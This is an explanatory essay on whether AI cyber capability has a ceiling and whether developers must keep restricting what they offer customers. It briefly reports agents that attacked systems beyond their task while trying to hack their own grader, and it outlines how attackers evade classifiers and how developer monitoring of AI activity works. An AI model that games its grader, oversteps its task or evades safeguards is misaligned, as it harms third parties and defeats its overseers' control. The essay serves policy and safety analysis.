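# AI cyber capability: whether it has a ceiling, and whether developers must limit service to stay within safety limits

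## What cyber capability is, how it is restricted, and two meanings of "ceiling"

An AI model's cyber capability is its ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems. By 2026 the strongest models were so capable that their developers no longer offered the full ability to every customer. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, sells one underlying model under two names: Fable, which anyone can buy, and Mythos, which vetted organisations get with fewer safeguards. Axios reported at the June launch, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that Fable 5 passed its riskier cyber, biology and chemistry requests to an older, weaker model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a similar arrangement for its Astra model, in which a group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first.

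### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to make it do something its owner does not allow. Suppose a mail server sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the name of an attachment and copies the name in without checking its length. A longer name spills over into neighbouring memory, where the server may keep the address of the next instruction it will run. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. In this example, the exploit is an attachment name whose extra bytes make the server run the sender's commands. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it, and so no patch exists.

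An exploit of this kind gets an attacker onto one machine. The attacker then usually has to gain higher privileges there, look for passwords and connections, move from machine to machine through the network, and stay unnoticed long enough to steal or destroy something. Security specialists call the whole sequence a kill chain. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by the large AI developers, advises developers to write out the chain and look for the steps where attackers tend to get stuck. It reasons that help at those steps is far more useful to an attacker than help anywhere else. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning what a model lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow. A model gives almost no uplift by explaining a well-documented flaw, since a search engine does the same, but it may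 give a great deal by finding the missing check in the mail server before anyone else does.

Cyber capability is hard to restrict because the early steps are also a defender's daily work. The maker of the mail server cannot add the missing check until someone notices that it is missing. Defenders also write exploits to prove that a suspected flaw is real and, later, to test whether the patch works. Even the later steps can be lawful, since companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and see how far they get. Testers differ from attackers in having permission, which is rarely evident from the text of a request.

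This overlap is called dual use, and it shapes what developers try to block. Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with Fable, but acknowledges that the same scan could be "the precursor to a cyberattack". It therefore does not try to block all security work, and trains its safeguards to sort cyber requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. The Frontier Model Forum considers malicious intent very difficult to detect in this field, and suggests looking at who is asking, what the target is, and whether the request touches one of the bottlenecks.

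### Where developers draw their thresholds

The large developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels at which a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems patched and configured to resist attack) or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is "Critical" if, with tools but without human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many important, hardened real-world systems, or if, told only what to achieve, it can invent a new way of attacking a hardened target and carry out the whole attack itself.

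A High rating is mostly about more of the attacks that already happen, while a Critical rating is about attacks without precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development and commits to halting development until it has specified them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Astra is the first model it has rated Critical.

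OpenAI may release even a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To find out what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and has the best tools available, so the rating doesn't describe what customers get.

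OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, repeats the Critical definition almost word for word as the third of its three cyber tiers and bases the second tier on the wording of High. Yet it defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, from a single incident. The dollar figure is at most a hundredth of the one in the older framework, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI derived the capability levels from the amounts of harm.

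Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this level when it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition specifies an outcome but no particular skills, so two testers could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the level.

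Anthropic is the hardest of the three to compare with the others. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed a "Cyber Operations" threshold for the company: the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one for automated research. None of these four concerns cyber attacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate framework written to comply with California's law on advanced AI. That framework sorts models into tiers for several risks, including cyber offence. Unlike OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, which are tied directly to the Critical rating, Anthropic's restrictions on Fable do not follow from any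 of the four thresholds in its scaling policy.

The definitions may also change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to suit more capable models.

### Five ways to restrict a model

The most thorough method is to make sure the model lacks the skills. A developer can keep material about hacking out of the training data, make a trained model "unlearn" it, or train the model on plausible but false information. The Frontier Model Forum describes unlearning and false training as largely experimental, and finds that developers do not use them widely against cyber misuse. One likely reason is that any good programmer needs the knowledge used to spot a missing length check, so removing it would make the model worse at programming.

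Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing the underlying skill. Developers show the model examples of good refusals and of helpful but harmless answers, then reward it for behaving the same way. Further training on harmful examples can undo this, and a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting the model, can get past it.

Safeguard classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that flag requests they judge dangerous. Some read the model's inputs and outputs, while others, called probes, read its internal activity. When a classifier flags a request, the developer can block the answer or use a fallback, which means answering with a less capable model. OpenAI listed this kind of rerouting among its options in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). When Anthropic blocks a request to Fable 5, it tells the user and sends the request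 to Claude Opus 4.8. Attackers can try to evade classifiers by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts.

Trusted access restricts capability by customer rather than by request. A developer vets people or organisations and gives those who pass the cyber capability that it withholds from the public. The Frontier Model Forum lists weaknesses in vetting: people fabricate credentials and change employers, some insiders are a threat, and small organisations may lack the staff to meet the requirements.

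The last method is delay. A developer can withhold a model from everyone while testing the safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra, or release it first to a few closely monitored users and expand access in stages.

Developers combine these methods because each one lets some misuse through, and they accept that the combination will too. OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defenders.

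Only some of these restrictions degrade service, in the sense that the customer gets a worse answer than the model could have given. Refusals and classifiers are the ones that interrupt a task. Fallback is the clearest case, since the customer chose one model and gets an answer from a weaker one. Degraded service is most frustrating when it results from a false positive, where a safeguard blocks or redirects a harmless request. Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier for Fable 5 flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

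The other methods also disadvantage users, but less visibly. A model that never learned a skill is weaker, but its users have no better version to compare it with. Delaying a release makes users wait but leaves existing services unchanged. Trusted access eases safeguards for the people it admits. Everyone else has the same safeguards they would have had anyway, but they also know that some people can avoid them.

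### Two questions behind one word

A "ceiling" on AI cyber capability can mean two things. One is a capability limit, a level beyond which a better model gains little further power to attack computer systems. Such a limit would depend on software, networks and what intelligence can do with them. The other is a deployment ceiling, the most cyber capability that a developer chooses to offer to users it has not vetted, which the developer can later change.

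Suppose a web browser has a hundred exploitable flaws. If each new model finds more of them than the last, but the developer restricts the public version to revealing only the ten most obvious, there is a deployment ceiling but no sign yet of a capability ceiling. If a model finds all hundred, capability has reached its limit for that browser, because later models cannot find any more. The developer could still sell that model to anyone without safeguards, in which case there would be no deployment ceiling.

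The example is simpler than reality. Programmers add new flaws as they write new code, and a model that finds the same hundred flaws at a tenth of the cost is more useful to an attacker. Harm can also stop growing while capability keeps rising, for instance if the browser's maker runs the same model first and patches everything it finds. Test scores alone are a poor guide to capability or harm. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get out of a model.

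A deployment ceiling can be absolute or relative. An absolute ceiling stays at a stated level. For example, a developer might decide that its public models will help find flaws but will never write working exploits for an up-to-date browser, and apply the same rule in 2026 and 2030. A relative ceiling depends on what other widely available models and tools can already do, and rises as they improve.

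Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, shows the difference between an absolute and a relative ceiling. Anthropic uses it as an example in a draft framework for rating jailbreaks. As IT Brief New Zealand reported, the company reasons that a model able to find Log4Shell before its disclosure would have given attackers a major advantage, whereas a model that finds it today adds nothing, because scanners and existing models can already find it. An absolute ceiling on finding flaws of that severity would rule out both cases, while a relative ceiling would rule out only the first.

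Developers' frameworks contain more relative limits than their thresholds suggest. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. Google considers other public models when deciding whether a release is acceptable, reasoning that one more model adds little risk where similar ones are already available with few safeguards. Its thresholds refer to a world without generative AI, so in effect Google judges whether a model is dangerous against a fixed baseline, but its standard for releasing the model shifts with what others have released. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates what it will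 do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

An absolute ceiling withholds more of a model's ability from the public with each generation, unless capability reaches a limit. Under a relative ceiling, the amount withheld depends on how far the developer is ahead of everyone else. Open-weight models matter a lot to this comparison because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run and modify them without safeguards, and nobody can recall them.

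Three positions follow. The first is that each generation of models will be better at attacking, so developers must withhold more each time to keep the danger within the same bounds. The second is that restrictions will level off or loosen, because capability or the harm it can do will reach a limit, or because defences and freely available models will catch up. The third is that the restrictions are a mistake, because they hinder defenders more than attackers and so leave the world's software less secure.

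## The case that restrictions must grow with each model generation

People who expect restrictions to grow worry that models are improving faster than the means of controlling them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it had begun to help build its successors. The other was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own, using software tools) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, though nobody had asked them to.

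OpenAI reacted to the incident in much the same way. In its August post on pacing, it wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead" of risks that grow as models become more capable. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety.

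Both companies were mostly discussing how they train and test models. Neither claimed that customers must get worse service with each new model, and that conclusion does not follow from their worries without further argument.

### A fixed limit and rising capability

If a developer sets a fixed cap on the cyber capability it offers the public and keeps building better models, it must withhold any capability above that cap. The withheld part then grows exactly as fast as capability does. Suppose the public version may reveal only ten of the browser's hundred exploitable flaws. If three successive models can find 30, 60 and 90 of the flaws, the developer has to withhold 20, then 50, then 80.

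OpenAI's recent history fits this pattern. In capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver breaks into a purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, OpenAI reported a score of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. It then began planning as though every new model could reach its High threshold. By August 2026, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The thresholds had stayed fixed while the models became more capable. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI responded by giving only a limited group of testers access to Astra's full capabilities.

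The arithmetic is correct, but in the browser example the public gets ten flaws from every model, so a customer who moves from the first model to the third loses nothing she had before, even though the developer withholds more from her with each model. The developer may still have to block more requests. It could safely let people ask the first model for the eighty-fifth flaw, because that model would have failed to find it, but it may have to block the same request to a later model that could. Most of the newly blocked requests, though, will be ones that older models could not have fulfilled.

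The argument also depends on the limit being absolute. Suppose instead that a developer withholds only what freely available models cannot yet do. A source in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If attackers could freely use models with that lag, the developer would withhold whatever capability it had gained in the past 90 days. That amount stays constant if progress is steady, and grows only if progress accelerates or the lag lengthens. Amodei believes that progress has accelerated, so on his view restrictions could grow for a while even under a relative limit.

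A developer can set an absolute limit without reference to its rivals, but the limit's benefits still depend on what those rivals offer. Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding it from customers provides very little protection.

### Fewer failures allowed as each one does more harm

Another argument concerns how reliable the safeguards have to be. The harm that a developer should expect from misuse of its model is roughly:

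expected harm = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × harm per success

The following figures are invented for illustration. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and a better model raises the harm from each success fivefold.

| | Attempts | Share getting through | Successes | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |
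| New model, same safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $5 million | $50 million |
| New model, stricter safeguards | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | $5 million | $10 million |

To keep risk at the same level, the developer must cut the share of attempts that get through from one in 100 to one in 500. If the next generation brought the same increase, the share would have to fall to one in 2,500. If a stronger model also attracted twice as many attackers, the developer would have to cut the share by a further half.

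Amodei expects harm per success to rise steeply. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible damage to keep growing if models become more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He acknowledges that the actual incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. His forecast also concerns agents that misbehave on their own. The agents in the incident were trying to hack the system that graded their performance, and a classifier that screens customers' requests would not have applied to them. So his example bears on how much damage one success could do, but not on how often a malicious customer would succeed.

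The calculation must also exclude harm that attackers could do without the model. If they can already cause $4 million of damage per success with free tools, the new model adds only $1 million, and the developer can again let 1% of attempts through. A developer whose old safeguards let through only 0.1% of attempts would already meet the new standard and would not need to tighten them.

The developer's task is harder than the table suggests because attackers who fail can reword the request and try again. If safeguards let through 0.2% of attempts, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore need both a low error rate and a way to detect repeated attempts and close the accounts behind them.

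### Stricter protection without worse service

A developer can let fewer attacks through without blocking more honest users if it improves its classifier. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score, and the developer blocks requests that score above a cut-off. Suppose also, again for illustration, that the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. At the developer's first cut-off, 1% of harmful requests slip through and 1% of harmless ones get blocked. To let through only 0.2% of harmful requests with the same classifier, the developer has to lower the cut-off, which blocks about 3.8% of harmless requests, nearly four times as many as before. With a better classifier that puts the centres of the two curves 12% further apart, it can let through 0.2% of harmful requests and still block only 1% of harmless ones.

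A developer can also check in stages. A detector that needs little computing power flags anything remotely suspicious, and a slower system that needs more then clears most of the harmless cases. OpenAI's internal monitoring works this way. Probes check every token (roughly, every word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If its staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

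OpenAI designed this system to monitor its own training runs, tests and use of Astra, so it could perform quite differently on customers' requests. But it shows that a developer can make protection stricter by using computing power and engineering, without refusing more requests. Customers might still face higher prices or slower answers.

Dual use limits how much classifiers can help, since no classifier can tell a penetration tester's request from an identical one by a thief. Unless the developer knows who is asking, it has to either refuse some legitimate requests or allow some malicious ones. If the most dangerous requests are also the ones that look most like defensive work, better classifiers will help least with those requests.

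It is hard to say whether safeguards will improve quickly enough. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon and says this will let safeguards "scale with model capability", but its post gives no figure for the share of dangerous activity that its monitoring misses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of a cyberattack depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them, and that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, though never zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice woefully inadequate, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

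If safeguards improve more slowly than harm per success grows, a developer that wants to keep risk constant has to block more or wait. Anthropic has chosen to wait and has paused the general release of its next models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### New kinds of capability: the cryptography episode

A new model may not only improve on what earlier models did but also do something none of them could, and its developer may then have to restrict a field it used to leave alone. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the cyber risks of models like Mythos "will not be the last that we must face", and suggested that biological risks might come next. Within cybersecurity, cryptography had opened up as a new field by December, when the public learned what AI models could do in it.

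Much of the cryptography that protects messages and payments relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A program's maker can patch a mistake such as a missing length check, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, and a serious enough one forces them all to switch to another. Many organisations had already planned to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers.

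*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traced the episode back to the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told two federal bodies that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The two bodies were the US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on AI testing. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

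VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied with the pause, but two anonymous sources in the Reuters story that Geo News carried said all three had. One of those sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounted that Anthropic first announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical. Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA urged organisations to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency cited private disclosures by AI companies, which concerned systems currently in use, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026). Many people confused the two findings. Johnson (2026) distinguished them in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents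 no ‘immediate threat’*, and pointed out that nobody had named the standards affected by the secret finding or explained how badly it damaged them.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also strengthening the safeguards on both their commercial and internal models to stop them "helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography", but the statement did not mention a pause.

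According to Geo News, the NSA is also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

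This is good evidence that a new capability can lead to a new restriction on customers. How much the restriction will affect them depends on exactly what the companies block, which they have not explained. Few customers try to invent attacks on widely used cryptography, so blocking only that would affect hardly anyone. Far more programmers use encryption in ordinary software, and a classifier that mistook checking their code for attacking the underlying mathematics would hinder their work.

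It is less clear that the restrictions will keep the knowledge from attackers. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted by Geo News, expects foreign companies to do whatever research Americans cannot, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months. That would be about two thirds of a 90-day lead, if the lead in cryptography is as short as the estimates for AI in general. Anthropic and OpenAI also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

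The companies can defend their research and restrict their customers without contradicting themselves. Research gives defenders an early warning, whereas a public model that found the same weaknesses would expose them to everyone at once. For weaknesses already found, the restriction mainly has to last until the vulnerable methods are out of use. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, though the rest of the internet may take much longer. Once the old methods are out of use, a model that could break them would be far less dangerous, except to people whose encrypted messages someone had already recorded.

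## The case that restrictions will level off or be relaxed

Some people expect restrictions on cyber capability to level off because the danger from flaws in ordinary software may fade. They argue that a program contains only so many exploitable flaws, and that defenders with the same models as attackers can remove them until attackers have little left to find. A separate argument applies even if the supply of flaws is unlimited. If a model is dangerous only when it gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, its developer can offer more of its ability as other models catch up.

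### Running out of flaws

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has made the boldest case for a limit. It wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find every one. In April 2026 it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then available to only a handful of organisations, had found them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

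Mozilla reasoned that attackers used to benefit from bugs that skilled people could find but automated tools could not. An attacker could spend months looking for one such bug, while a defender had to find them all. If a model can find everything an expert can, each discovery takes little effort and the attacker loses much of that advantage. Mozilla also doubts that future models will uncover kinds of flaws that people cannot understand. It says that an elite researcher could have found every bug Mozilla had seen so far, and that programmers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether the code is correct.

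If Mozilla is right, capability has a limit for each program, as in the example of the browser with a hundred flaws. But nobody can tell from 271 fixes how many flaws remain. The evidence would be better if Mozilla ran each new model on the patched browser and found fewer serious flaws each time.

### The dispute over sparse and dense vulnerabilities

Security researchers were arguing about how many flaws remain in software long before AI could find them. The answer matters because a patch only stops an attacker who would otherwise have found and used the same flaw. Suppose defenders fix 50 flaws in a program, an attacker working separately would have found 10, and both find flaws at random. If the program has 100 flaws, the defenders will fix, on average, 5 of the attacker's 10. If it has 10,000, they will probably fix none. Researchers call flaws "sparse" in the first case and "dense" in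 the second.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tried to measure this in 2004. If patching depletes the supply of flaws, people should find fewer of them as a program ages. In the simplest model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of flaws left, so it falls exponentially:

discoveries per month at age *t* = *N* × *b* × e^(−*bt*)

Here *N* is the number of flaws at release and *b* determines how quickly people find them. Rescorla looked for such a decline in a public database of vulnerabilities. Regressions on four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, showed no statistically significant fall. Pooling all the data did produce a fall, but this method was biased towards finding one, since recent programs had not existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them. Even in the pooled data, the supply of flaws took years to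 halve. Rescorla gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, and the fitted exponential curve implies about 2.8. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

Rescorla also pointed out that announcing a flaw has a cost, because attackers learn of it and many owners are slow to patch. Ignoring the cost of the search, an announcement reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (harm from secret attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks

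where *p* is the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw anyway. If flaws are dense, *p* is close to zero and the announcement does more harm than good.

Rescorla could not measure how hard people were searching for flaws, a weakness that matters for AI. If more people searched a program as it became popular, they could have kept finding flaws at a steady rate even as fewer remained.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, did find that vulnerabilities were being depleted in OpenBSD, an operating system whose programmers review its code unusually closely. A larger study with Stuart Schechter a year later confirmed the depletion, but found that it began later and went more slowly than Ozment had first estimated. One OpenBSD flaw, which let an attacker crash the system, went unnoticed for 27 years until Mythos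 found it. The programmer who added it in 1998 described the mistake in *The day after the zero-days* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. He had spent thirty years finding vulnerabilities and had reviewed the code himself without noticing the flaw.

In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others. If so, attackers and defenders will find the same ones more often than by chance. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Schneier concluded that the US government should disclose almost all the flaws it finds, and that tools which remove whole classes of easy flaws greatly improve security.

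Dan Geer, another security specialist, took up Schneier's question in a 2014 talk included in Kill Screen. He said that fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but fixing one out of six thousand "has no detectable value". Geer believed flaws were scarce enough that the US government could buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them. He said machine-written code might change his analysis, though he could not say in which direction.

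The two sides may have been describing different things. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposed that flaws are sparse in any one well-studied program, such as Chrome, but that there is an enormous amount of code in the world. If so, researchers can make Chrome safer by fixing its flaws without making much difference to software as a whole.

Two theoretical papers address the question. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that "dense", a term borrowed from mathematics, is too loose a metaphor to be formally useful, but that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) proves that a 622-line program can generate infinitely many distinct vulnerabilities. However, the program was written for that purpose, and deleting its 622 lines would remove them all.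 The paper also distinguishes these vulnerabilities from the far smaller number that attackers exploit.

The value of patching depends on the share of flaws that defenders fix, and AI could increase that share a great deal. In the example above, 10,000 flaws seem inexhaustible to a team that fixes 50, but a team that fixes 9,000 would leave only 1,000. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, argues in *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow* that people treated vulnerabilities as sparse for so long because their tools found them slowly. It also warns that fixing now lags behind finding. Rescorla's data come from a time when people did most of the searching, so the data are weak evidence against Mozilla's prediction.

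### Proving that code has no flaws of a given kind

Even after a long search, a defender cannot be sure that no flaw remains. Formal verification can rule out flaws of a specified kind, using a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. For the mail server with 256 bytes for an attachment's name, the property might be that no name, however long, makes the server write outside those bytes. A proof would rule out that flaw for every possible name, not just the names somebody had tested.

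Such proofs used to take experts years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make them far cheaper, because a model can write them without needing to be trusted. If a step is false, the checking program rejects the proof and the model tries again.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in proofs about software, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the standard defences no longer suffice, because AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software.

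Claude's proofs covered 239 fuzz-test entry points, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explained. A fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to some of a library's functions. For each entry point, Claude proved that the compiled program would exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). This is narrower than proving that the libraries are secure. The proofs assume that the program runs on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor, and they do not cover library functions that the fuzz tests never call.

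According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat much like the one in the mail server. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the published specification, a stronger result than proving that the code never crashes.

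RISC-V is much less common than x86, the processor design in most personal computers and servers. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two security companies believe is the first published proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86. Like Claude's proofs, it concerns the compiled machine code, so a bug in the compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine code) cannot invalidate it. If such proofs become routine, whole classes of flaw could disappear from verified software, leaving none of those flaws for a stronger model to find.

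### New code, old machines and stolen passwords

Fixing old flaws reduces the total only if programmers add new ones more slowly than defenders remove them. Suppose programmers add 100 exploitable flaws a year to some body of software, and defenders remove half of those present each year. The total settles at 200, where additions and removals are equal. If AI helps defenders remove 90% a year, it settles at about 111. But if AI also helps people write five times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, the total settles at about 556, more than before anyone used AI. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects some software to become so cheap that people constantly write it, change it and throw it away. The result depends on how many flaws AI leaves in the code it writes. Kleppmann would want AI to prove that code correct, and would then prefer it to handwritten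 code.

A flaw also remains useful to attackers on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. Geer noted in 2010 that patching in practice "follows a half-life curve, and thus never completes". If half of the remaining machines get a patch each month, one in eight is still exposed after three months. Some machines may never get it. In his 2014 talk, Geer described cheap home routers whose code was already four or five years old on average, and asserted that their manufacturers could no longer rebuild it from source. Attackers also sometimes work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes, which Anthropic gives as a reason for blocking Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically.

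For these reasons, the LessWrong forecast *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI's ability to find flaws will eventually favour defenders, but only after a difficult period in 2026 and 2027 while patches roll out slowly. It predicts that AI's ability to write exploits will favour attackers, with one defensive exception. If so, developers may be able to relax limits on finding flaws well before limits on exploiting them.

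Proofs also have gaps. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only the property somebody stated and the model of the computer they chose. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. For example, a proof that a mail server has no memory errors would not rule out the server showing one customer's mail to another.

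A verified program can also be vulnerable because of flaws in the software it runs on. In *Who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes had Claude fuzz a compression library written in Lean, a language designed for machine-checked proofs. More than 105 million test runs turned up four inputs that caused crashes and one memory vulnerability. The most serious problem was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing a system called verified, because people use the word for many different things.

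Many attacks need no software flaw. If an employee tells a caller her password, the caller can sign in as her even if every program works as intended. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, deception is especially important to the most capable attackers, who have time and money to prepare it. So some of today's restrictions would still have a reason even if software were perfect. Fable 5's classifiers also try to block help with password guessing, ransomware and phishing messages that deliver malicious software, and Mozilla's bug fixes do not make any of these less harmful.

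The argument that flaws are finite is therefore strongest for well-maintained programs that update themselves, such as Firefox. An AI developer could safely stop restricting searches for flaws in those programs much sooner than in old routers.

### Danger relative to what attackers already have

The other argument for looser restrictions does not depend on how many flaws exist. Anthropic has built it into Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale that rates each jailbreak on four axes.

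| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes much effort and skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
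| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it confidential | The technique is already public |

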